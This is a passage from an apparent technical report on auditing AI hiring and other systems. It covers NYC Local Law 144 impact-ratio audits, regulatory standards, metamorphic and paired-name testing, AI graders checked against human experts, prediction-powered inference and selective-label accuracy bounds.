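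The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

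The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks suitable people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. If recruiters mostly contact the people at the top of a ranked list, auditing the tool alone could give quite different ratios from auditing the whole process.

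#### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried to turn this law into something an auditor could give an opinion on. Their "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks the law into conditions. The system must satisfy all of them, and each must be specific enough for the auditor to judge unambiguously from the available evidence.

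The audit then has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works and who uses it. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then writes a public report stating which criteria the system met, the overall outcome and their opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

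Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for Local Law 144. Eight concern the impact analysis and require the auditee, among other things, to define the tool, describe the data, say what counts as a positive outcome and disclose the ratios. Three require someone in the organisation to be accountable for the risk of bias, with defined duties and evidence of having carried them out. The other three require a risk assessment. The law requires neither an accountable person nor a risk assessment, but Lam and colleagues consider a purely numerical audit too narrow. In one of their examples, a risk assessment finds that candidates on the first page of results are much more likely to be contacted, and the auditor of the ratios then has to check whether the chosen measure reflects this.

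This makes the auditee's choices visible and forces it to defend them, which is an improvement over a table of ratios alone. It doesn't settle which choices are right. One company could count an interview as the positive outcome and another a job offer, and both might defend their choice well enough to pass. The criteria require the auditee to disclose its ratios, but not to reach 0.8. Lam and colleagues concede that such an audit depends on the quality of the law behind it. They also warn that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, or clients from looking for a lenient one. All of them worked for Brown's firm, BABL AI, so they know the market firsthand.

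#### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the results in late 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

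The data do not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city.

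Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio because publishing it could help someone suing them for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not protect them if they publish. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, but the missing reports make the published ratios a poor guide to the tools in use.

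Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to, because Wright and colleagues counted single ratios, about 30 per report on average, whereas an audit enters the 53% if just one of its ratios is low. With that many groups, some of them small, a low ratio can also occur by chance. A pass mark of 0.8 would therefore also need rules on whether every group has to reach it and how many people a group must contain.

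The audits also fail ICAEW's test for whether a law is specific enough. An impact ratio compares a group with the most-selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few records of its own, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. As with the lottery, random scores should give nearly equal results for every group, so those results were not evidence about the tool.

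Missing information about applicants matters even more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far that could change the results. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

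Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes they were all rejected, and the upper limit that they all advanced. In the example with 40 of 100 women advancing, 20 unknown applicants would put the women's rate between 33% and 50%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers accept is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, still far too high for a reader to treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a clear pass.

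#### What the city checked

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one.

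Part of the gap has a simple explanation: the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 findings are also only potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all of them fully. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but not the one to look for violations beyond complaints. (The writers' firm, DCI, carries out bias audits under the law.)

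All 32 companies were on the list because they had already published an audit, so neither review could show how many employers should have published one but did not. Wright and colleagues left that question open, and a stricter reading of the published reports would not answer it. The department may become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

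### Existing standards and what they leave open

Like New York, three international standards on AI set no pass marks. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the management-system standard for AI, do not cover outputs. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It addresses auditor competence, one of the gaps that Ema and colleagues noted in 2023, but adds no measure of performance. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) gives guidance on evaluating each quality characteristic of an AI system, but its users still have to choose the target values for their own system.

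ICAEW says the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is not a suitable set of criteria on its own, and someone first has to convert it into control objectives specific to the organisation. The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 42001. Jackson likewise says auditors start from such frameworks but have to supplement them, either alone or with the software's developers.

In July 2025 two accounting bodies, the AICPA and CPA Canada, published a joint paper on AI assurance, announced in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper identifies the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles, particularly for qualities such as fairness and explainability. It proposes that the organisation responsible for the system, or whoever commissions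 the audit, could select the criteria, and that whoever commissions the audit should decide whether they are appropriate. This keeps auditors from choosing the criteria they audit against, but it lets a vendor that commissions an audit of its own service both select the criteria and approve them.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, and Robert Seamans of New York University expects whatever Europe develops to become the de facto standard. The Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. An auditor could check a declared figure, but the Act does not specify what level is appropriate for screening job applicants, or whether the metric must cover the people the system rejects.

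The Act relies on harmonised standards to fill in such details. These are European technical standards that give providers that follow them a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Because the standards were not ready, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Even a finished standard may prescribe how to choose and report an accuracy metric without setting a number, since one figure is unlikely to suit the hiring of both warehouse workers and surgeons. The provider would still have to derive its threshold from a comparator or from the harm that errors cause, and the auditor would have to judge whether the derivation is sound.

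## Testing outputs when the correct answer is not known

An auditor can check a provider's declared accuracy only by finding out which outputs were right. Software testers call any means of deciding this a test oracle. For a payroll program, the tax rules are the oracle. The test oracle problem arises when no such means exists, or when applying it to enough cases would cost too much.

Nobody can list in advance all the right answers to an open-ended question. A contract has many good summaries, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a given summary is good. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that a language model's output can change when the prompt is slightly reworded, or even when it stays the same. Developers who build on an existing model also no longer need labelled examples to train it, so they usually have none for testing either. The right answer to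 a prediction exists but may become known late or never. A lender learns after ten years whether a ten-year loan was sound, and the employer in the recruitment example never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Testers can find many errors without knowing the correct answer by checking an output against a rule, comparing it with other outputs, or asking people to judge it.

### Properties that must always hold

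Some requirements apply to every output, whatever the right answer is. If the recruitment service gives scores from 0 to 100, a score of 104 is a fault. If the law requires a licence for the job, the service must not advance someone without one. The tester writes each requirement as a rule that a program can check, runs the service on many inputs and lists the outputs that break a rule. Since nobody has to know which applicants are suitable, the program can check every output rather than a sample.

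Random outputs complicate testing, so *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) distinguishes a verdict on one run from a verdict that combines repeated runs under the same conditions. If a service breaks a rule in 10% of runs on some input, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault.

An output that breaks a rule is strong evidence of a fault, provided the rule is correct. A pass is much weaker evidence that the output is right, because a score of 41 can be valid under the rule and still be too low for an excellent applicant.

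### Metamorphic testing

Someone who does not know the square of 7,319 still knows that −7,319 has the same square. If a program returns two different squares, it has a bug, although the comparison does not tell which result is wrong. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 to make use of this kind of knowledge. A metamorphic relation specifies how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a certain way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

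*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the system, *x*₁ the original input and *x*₂ the changed one. *R*ᵢ might be "*x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁" and *R*ₒ "the two answers are the same". The tester runs the system on both inputs and reports a violation if *R*ₒ does not hold. A person writes the relation once, and a program can then apply it to any number of inputs.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2). The models answered questions about a text, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and identified how two things in a text are related. On average, their outputs violated the relation in 18% of the tests. The rate was close to zero for some relations and 80% for one. These models are now old, so the 18% is not a current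 failure rate, but the results about the method should stay relevant for longer.

The researchers checked 967 violations by hand for false alarms and judged about 62% to be genuine. Some false alarms occurred because the change to the input had gone too far, as when a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others occurred because both answers were acceptable. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but the program that compared the answers could treat "son" and "successor" as a contradiction.

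The researchers also counted the errors that their tests failed to flag, which they could do because their datasets had known answers. The clearest case is judging whether one sentence follows from another, because only three answers are possible. The model's original answer was wrong in about 29% of these tests. It was wrong and the relation was violated in only 6%, so the method flagged about a fifth of the wrong answers. In another 13% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated. Some of those were false alarms, but others were errors on the changed input, which a test with labels for only the original inputs would have missed.

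Stricter relations can nearly eliminate false alarms. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from statements in formal logic, rewrites them using laws that preserve their meaning, and translates the result into ordinary language. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". On 3,091 pairs of problems, six models violated the relation in 21% to 29% of cases. An audit of 360 reported violations found only five false alarms. However, an AI model did the first round of the audit and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so they would not have seen any false alarm the model missed. The method also does not detect consistent mistakes. Depending on the model, both answers were wrong in 14% to 22% of the pairs without any violation.

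Few fields have such laws. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes mathematical optimisation as a rare exception and notes that testers elsewhere guess their relations or collect them from others, so the relations may be invalid. In recruitment, whoever writes the relations decides what ought to matter in an application.

Metamorphic tests also work on a complete service. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same content to four commercial document services as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files, in 48,000 runs. In 41% of cases, the decision differed between at least two formats. Some of these differences may be random, since the services often changed their decision when they received the same file again. But the format clearly mattered too. On one dataset of personal and medical records,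 average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV. A tester could not have found this fault by typing the text straight into the model, because that bypasses the step in which the service reads the file.

### Pairs that differ in one personal attribute

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The same design works for an AI service. The tester submits two versions of an application that differ only in the name, and the service should make the same decision on both.

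Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models and 24,024 pairs per model. Pairs in which both versions get the same decision reveal no preference, so the result depends on the others. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

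Of the 13 models released since then, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. An auditor could not have predicted the direction of the bias from results for an older model.

The gap is a net figure, so it can hide many inconsistent decisions. Llama 3.1 8B decided 3,643 pairs (15%) differently, but its gap was only 3 points because most of the differences cancelled out. An auditor looking for discrimination between groups would report the 3-point gap, while one applying the criterion that a name must never change a decision would report the 15%.

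The test itself can also create a disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés that included a section hinting at the applicant's ethnic background with versions that left it out. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. A tester should therefore present each pair in both orders and ask for the same kind of decision the real service makes.

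Even a well-designed paired test covers only the attributes the tester altered. A service could treat names identically and still penalise career breaks, which would affect more women than men.

### Three relations for the recruitment service

Suppose the recruitment service scores applications for a warehouse job from 0 to 100 and advances those with at least 60. An auditor writes three relations:

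1. Replacing the applicant's first name with one typical of the other sex must not change the decision.
2. Adding a forklift licence, which the job advertisement lists as an advantage, must not lower the score.
3. Submitting the same text as a Word file instead of a PDF must not change the decision.

The auditor submits six invented applications four times each, once unchanged and once with each change. Violations are in bold.

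| Application | Unchanged | Other name | Licence added | Word file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 81 | 88 | 82 |
| B | 74 | 73 | 79 | **58** |
| C | 63 | **57** | 70 | 61 |
| D | 58 | 59 | **55** | **62** |
| E | 41 | 42 | 49 | 40 |
| F | 35 | 35 | 35 | 36 |

The 18 tests produced four violations: one of the first relation, one of the second and two of the third. C advances under one name and not under the other, so at least one of those decisions is wrong. The auditor can conclude this without knowing whether C is suitable.

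Before attributing a violation to the name or the file type, the auditor should resubmit the unchanged applications several times. If D's original PDF scores anywhere from 55 to 62 across these runs, both of D's violations may be due to randomness. That would still be a fault, because whether D gets an interview would depend on luck, but the developers would need a different fix.

The count also depends on how strictly the auditor writes the relations. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) requires the better-qualified applicant to win and counts a tie as an error. By that rule F would be a fifth violation, since the licence did not raise the score. The researchers generated a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 job descriptions, then added or removed one to three qualifications to create pairs in which one candidate was known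 to be better. Nine models then chose between the candidates or abstained. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of the pairs. Llama 3.3 70B did so in half or fewer when the candidates differed by a single qualification. Most models erred mainly by failing to choose, rather than by choosing the worse candidate. On anonymised real résumés, the models' scores were 9 percentage points lower on average, which suggests that invented applications make the task too easy.

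Castleman and colleagues call a good result on such tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose application E comes from someone with ten years of warehouse experience under job titles that are common abroad, and any recruiter would arrange an interview. The service rejected E all four times, so it passed all three tests on E while making what may be the worst mistake in the table. A service that gave everyone a score of 0 would pass all 18 tests. Passing 14 of the 18 therefore doesn't mean that the service is 78% accurate, and we can't use that result to estimate how many of the 800 people it rejected were suitable.

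### Comparing independent systems

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task. If the task has only one correct answer and two systems give different answers, at least one is wrong. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes this kind of comparison as a pseudo-oracle, because it points to likely faults without establishing the right answer. If several answers are valid, a disagreement is only a reason to investigate.

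Outputs on which models disagree are often worth checking. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published specification for their behaviour. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models' responses strongly disagreed. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models annotated 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and accuracy fell as disagreement among the models rose. The auditor of the recruitment service could run two other screening systems on the 800 rejected applications and ask recruiters to first review those that either system would have advanced.

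*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) explains that shared training data and defaults make agreement between models much weaker evidence of correctness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

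Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used résumé ratings, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If several vendors trained their systems on past hiring decisions that undervalued applicants with career breaks, the systems would reject the same suitable people. The auditor should at least choose systems from different providers, since *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found much more variation between providers than among one provider's models.

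### Expert panels

Experts can judge cases for which no rule or comparison gives an answer. The auditor picks cases at random and has two or more experts judge each one separately, following written instructions and without seeing the service's output. The auditor measures how much the experts agree before combining their verdicts.

A simple percentage can mislead here. Suppose two recruiters read 100 rejected applications, each finds 10 of them suitable, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is a measure that takes out this chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

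κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This reflects the recruiters' agreement more accurately than the 90%, because they agreed on only five of the 15 applications that at least one of them thought suitable.

How well experts agree depends heavily on the question. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether AI models comply with norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 1,000 responses for it, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 to 0.89. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated AI-written analyses of human rights cases for comprehensiveness. Their agreement was only 0.09 on alpha, a similar measure, but all three ranked the tested set-ups in the same order. An auditor could use such a panel to compare two systems, but not to fail a system on individual scores.

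Experts can also agree on a mistake. Recruiters who share a prejudice against foreign job titles would all reject E, and their kappa would be high. Adding recruiters from the same firm would not help, but the auditor can also run a paired test on the panel by giving different recruiters the same application under different names.

### AI graders checked against people

Paying experts to read thousands of outputs is too expensive, so testers often use a language model as the grader. The grader's own performance is also unknown, so the auditor has to test it first. Experts grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the auditor compares their grades with the grader's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also checks whether a verdict changes when two answers swap places, whether the grader prefers longer answers, and whether different graders make the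 same errors.

Checks published in 2026 vary widely. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents' memory over long tasks and supplies a reference answer for each question. *AppellateGen* (2026) has models write appeal judgments. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one grader with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries.

| Study | Whom the AI grader was compared with | Agreement |
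|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* | Human annotators, 300 answers | 92.7% |
| *SciIntBench* | A second AI grader, 20,548 responses | 96.3% (κ = 0.94) |
| *AppellateGen* | Four legal experts, 50 cases | κ = 0.45 on a categorical prediction; correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 on quality |
| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Average of three annotators | Correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Narayanan | Three experts | Correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 |
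| Narayanan | Five crowdworkers | Correlations of 0.03 to 0.07 |

AI graders agreed with people most closely in *AMA-Bench*, where a reference answer was available. An auditor without ground truth is in a situation more like that of the legal studies. The very high figure for *SciIntBench* measures agreement between two AI graders, which might not agree with people. In the human rights study, the AI graders agreed with one another (alpha 0.41) far more than the annotators did, but matched the annotators' average only weakly. This is partly because the annotators barely agreed with one another, and no grader can closely match an average of such ratings.

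The averaged ratings from each of Narayanan's two panels, one of experts and one of crowdworkers, were reliable, but the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI grader did. Making the grader 64 times larger did not close the gap. An auditor who reports that a grader "agrees with humans" therefore has to specify which group of people it agrees with.

A grader can also have high overall agreement with human reviewers while missing every case that matters. Suppose recruiters read 100 rejected applications and find 10 suitable. A grader that calls all 100 unsuitable agrees with the recruiters 90% of the time, but it has a kappa of 0 and finds none of the 10 applicants whom the service wrongly rejected. The auditor should report separately how many of those 10 the grader identified as suitable. The auditor can then use a known error rate to correct the grader's totals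 statistically, but not its decision on any one applicant.

Using several graders helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

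9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent graders would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. But the panel was also equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on other tasks, including ones where it was far more accurate. Going from five graders to nine added only about 0.2 of a vote. If the recruitment service runs on a similar model, all nine could approve E's rejection for the same bad reason.

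## Estimating error rates from few labels and rare failures

An AI grader that makes mistakes can still help an auditor estimate an error rate, as long as people check a random sample of the same kind of cases. Suppose a service answers customers' questions, and experts check 200 of its answers, picked at random. They find 26 wrong, or 13%. Another random 200 would have given a somewhat different figure, so the auditor adds a 95% margin of uncertainty:

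1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047

The error rate is therefore probably between about 8% and 18%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many checked answers.

The AI grader is cheaper, so the auditor has it read 10,000 other answers, and it flags 12% of them as wrong. The margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, but it applies to the share that the grader flags, not the share that is wrong. If the experts would have found 15% wrong, the narrow range of 11.4% to 12.6% misses the true rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a grader's raw scores, even if the grader has agreed well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

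### Correcting a grader with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines the experts' few verdicts with the grader's many. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the grader's average on the unchecked cases and add the average gap between human and grader on the checked ones. In the example, the grader also reads the 200 answers that the experts checked, and flags 10% of them:

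12% + (13% − 10%) = 15%

The result is higher than the experts' 13% because the grader flagged a smaller share of answers in the checked sample than elsewhere. This suggests that the sample happened to contain proportionally fewer wrong answers.

The margin depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about individual answers. Suppose their verdicts on the 200 were as follows:

| | Grader flags the answer | Grader accepts the answer |
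|---|---|---|
| Experts find it wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Experts find it right | 2 | 172 |

The gap is +1 for the eight errors that the grader missed, −1 for its two false alarms and 0 for the other 190 answers. These gaps have a variance of 0.049, and the grader's 10,000 other verdicts have a variance of 0.106. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.049 ÷ 200 + 0.106 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.031

So the auditor can report an error rate of 15%, with a range of 12% to 18%. Without the grader, the experts would have had to check about 440 answers to get the same margin. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so running the grader on a million answers would narrow the margin by less than a tenth of a point.

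A poor grader makes the estimate worse. If it still flagged 20 of the 200 answers, but only five of them were among the experts' 26, the margin would grow to 5.9 points, wider than the 4.7 points from the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the grader a weight, λ, that depends on how useful its verdicts are:

estimate = 13% + λ × (12% − 10%)

A weight of 1 gives the original 15%, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which the weighted version's ranges were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the original method's.

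The auditor has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds uncertainty. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted version beats human labels alone only if the grader's verdicts correlate strongly enough with the human ones, and that the required correlation depends on the number of labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The good grader in the example has a squared correlation of 0.58, and the poor one 0.01. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

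#### When the correction fails

The checked answers have to come from the same population as the unchecked ones. If the auditee chose the 200, or if they all came from customers who complained, the gap measured on them may not apply to the rest. The auditor also can't use the same 200 labels both to improve the grader's instructions and to measure its errors, because the grader would do better on those answers than on new ones. The method corrects the grader only towards the experts' judgments, so if the experts all overlook the same kind of mistake, the estimate won't include it.

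The formula is also unreliable when the experts and the grader rarely disagree. If they agreed on all 200 answers, the measured gap would have no variance, and the formula would treat the grader as perfect. But a grader that is wrong 1% of the time could plausibly match the experts on all 200. That error rate matters a great deal if the service itself fails only about 1% of the time.

An auditor may want to reuse labels after a developer updates a model, since the grader stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with an older correction, which uses the share of right answers that the grader accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The correction divides by *J*, the sum of these two shares minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point before the division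 becomes ten points after it.

Fiedler had AI graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. One grader had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, so labels for one model were a poor guide to the grader's mistakes on the other. In one comparison that shared labels between the models, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. An auditor therefore needs some fresh human labels for each version of a service, if only to check that the grader still makes the same errors.

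### Estimating accuracy without labels

When nobody can label current cases, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from only the inputs and the model's outputs, which *Suitability Filter* (2025) calls unsupervised accuracy estimation. This can't work without assumptions. For example, two factories could send a scratch detector identical pictures of a faint line that is a scratch in one factory and a harmless mark in the other. The detector would then have different error rates in the two factories despite giving the same outputs.

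One approach reweights old test results to match the new inputs. Suppose the detector errs on 2% of bright pictures and 10% of dark ones. If 80% of the test pictures were bright, its error rate in the test was 3.6%. If only half of the factory's pictures are bright, the estimate for the factory is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

This is right only if the detector does as well on the factory's dark pictures as it did on the test's dark pictures. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods share a general form of this assumption, which is that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. A new paint that makes scratches harder to see would violate that assumption.

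Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its own outputs, after comparing confidence with accuracy on older labelled data. Researchers can also train a second model to predict the first model's accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) explains that the second model learns from several labelled datasets, using a description of how far each one differs from the training data, paired with the first model's accuracy on it. These methods need fewer labels on the newest data, but they still require earlier data that has been labelled.

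*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared label-free estimates with the true error rates of radar detectors under changing conditions. Most estimates from POT, which was less sensitive to the changes than a rival method, were off by less than 10 percentage points. An error of that size is acceptable in an alarm that tells an operator to collect labels, but it is far too large for an auditor verifying a 5% limit, because a detector with a true error rate of 12% could appear to pass.

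The estimates tend to get worse as the data change, which is when they matter most. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that many methods rely only on the outputs of the model under test, whose biases grow with that change. It combines those outputs with the predictions of a second, more general model, which improved the estimates across a range of datasets. But if the two models make the same mistakes, as AI graders often do, their agreement will make the tested model's accuracy look too high.

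### Outcomes that nobody sees

The recruitment service has a different gap in its data. Suppose the employer hires all 200 applicants whom the service advances, 160 of them do well, and nobody knows how the 800 rejected applicants would have done. A decision is right if the service advanced someone who does well or rejected someone who would not have. If none of the 800 would have done well, the service made 160 + 800 = 960 right decisions out of 1,000, an accuracy of 96%. If all of them would have done well, it made only 160, an accuracy of 16%.

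The 80% accuracy among those hired is probably a biased estimate of accuracy across all applicants, because the service itself decided which outcomes would be missing. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) notes that leaving out cases with missing outcomes generally biases the result unless the outcomes are missing completely at random.

#### Filling the gap with a model

Lenders have long had the problem of not knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In one method, called reject inference, they model repayment among accepted applicants and apply the model to the rejected ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses methods of this kind but stresses that the data alone cannot determine average performance.

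*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the data give a single figure. Among applicants with the same recorded information, acceptance must be unrelated to how they would turn out. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of being accepted and some chance of being rejected.

Human recruiters often violate the first condition. If they liked something in an interview that nobody wrote down, the people they accepted differ from the people they rejected in ways that the records do not show. A service that decides only from recorded data can satisfy this condition, provided the auditor gets all of it. But if the service rejects everyone who scores below 60, it violates the second condition, because those applicants have no chance of being accepted. Any estimate for them is an extrapolation from people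 with higher scores.

#### Narrowing the range

A weaker assumption gives a narrower range instead of a single figure. The auditor might assume that the 800 rejected applicants are no more likely to be suitable than those hired. Then at most 80% of them, or 640, would have done well, and the accuracy is at least 32%. This assumption is plausible for most services, but not for one that systematically rejects the best people.

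Differences between decision-makers also help, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses them to derive the narrowest range that the data and the paper's assumptions allow. Suppose the employer had randomly assigned another 1,000 applicants to a lenient recruiter, who hired 500, and 350 of them did well. Between 350 and 850 of the recruiter's 1,000 applicants were then suitable. Because the assignment was random, about the same should be true of the service's 1,000 applicants. The service found 160 suitable people, so it must have missed between 190 and 690, which puts its accuracy between 27% and 77%.

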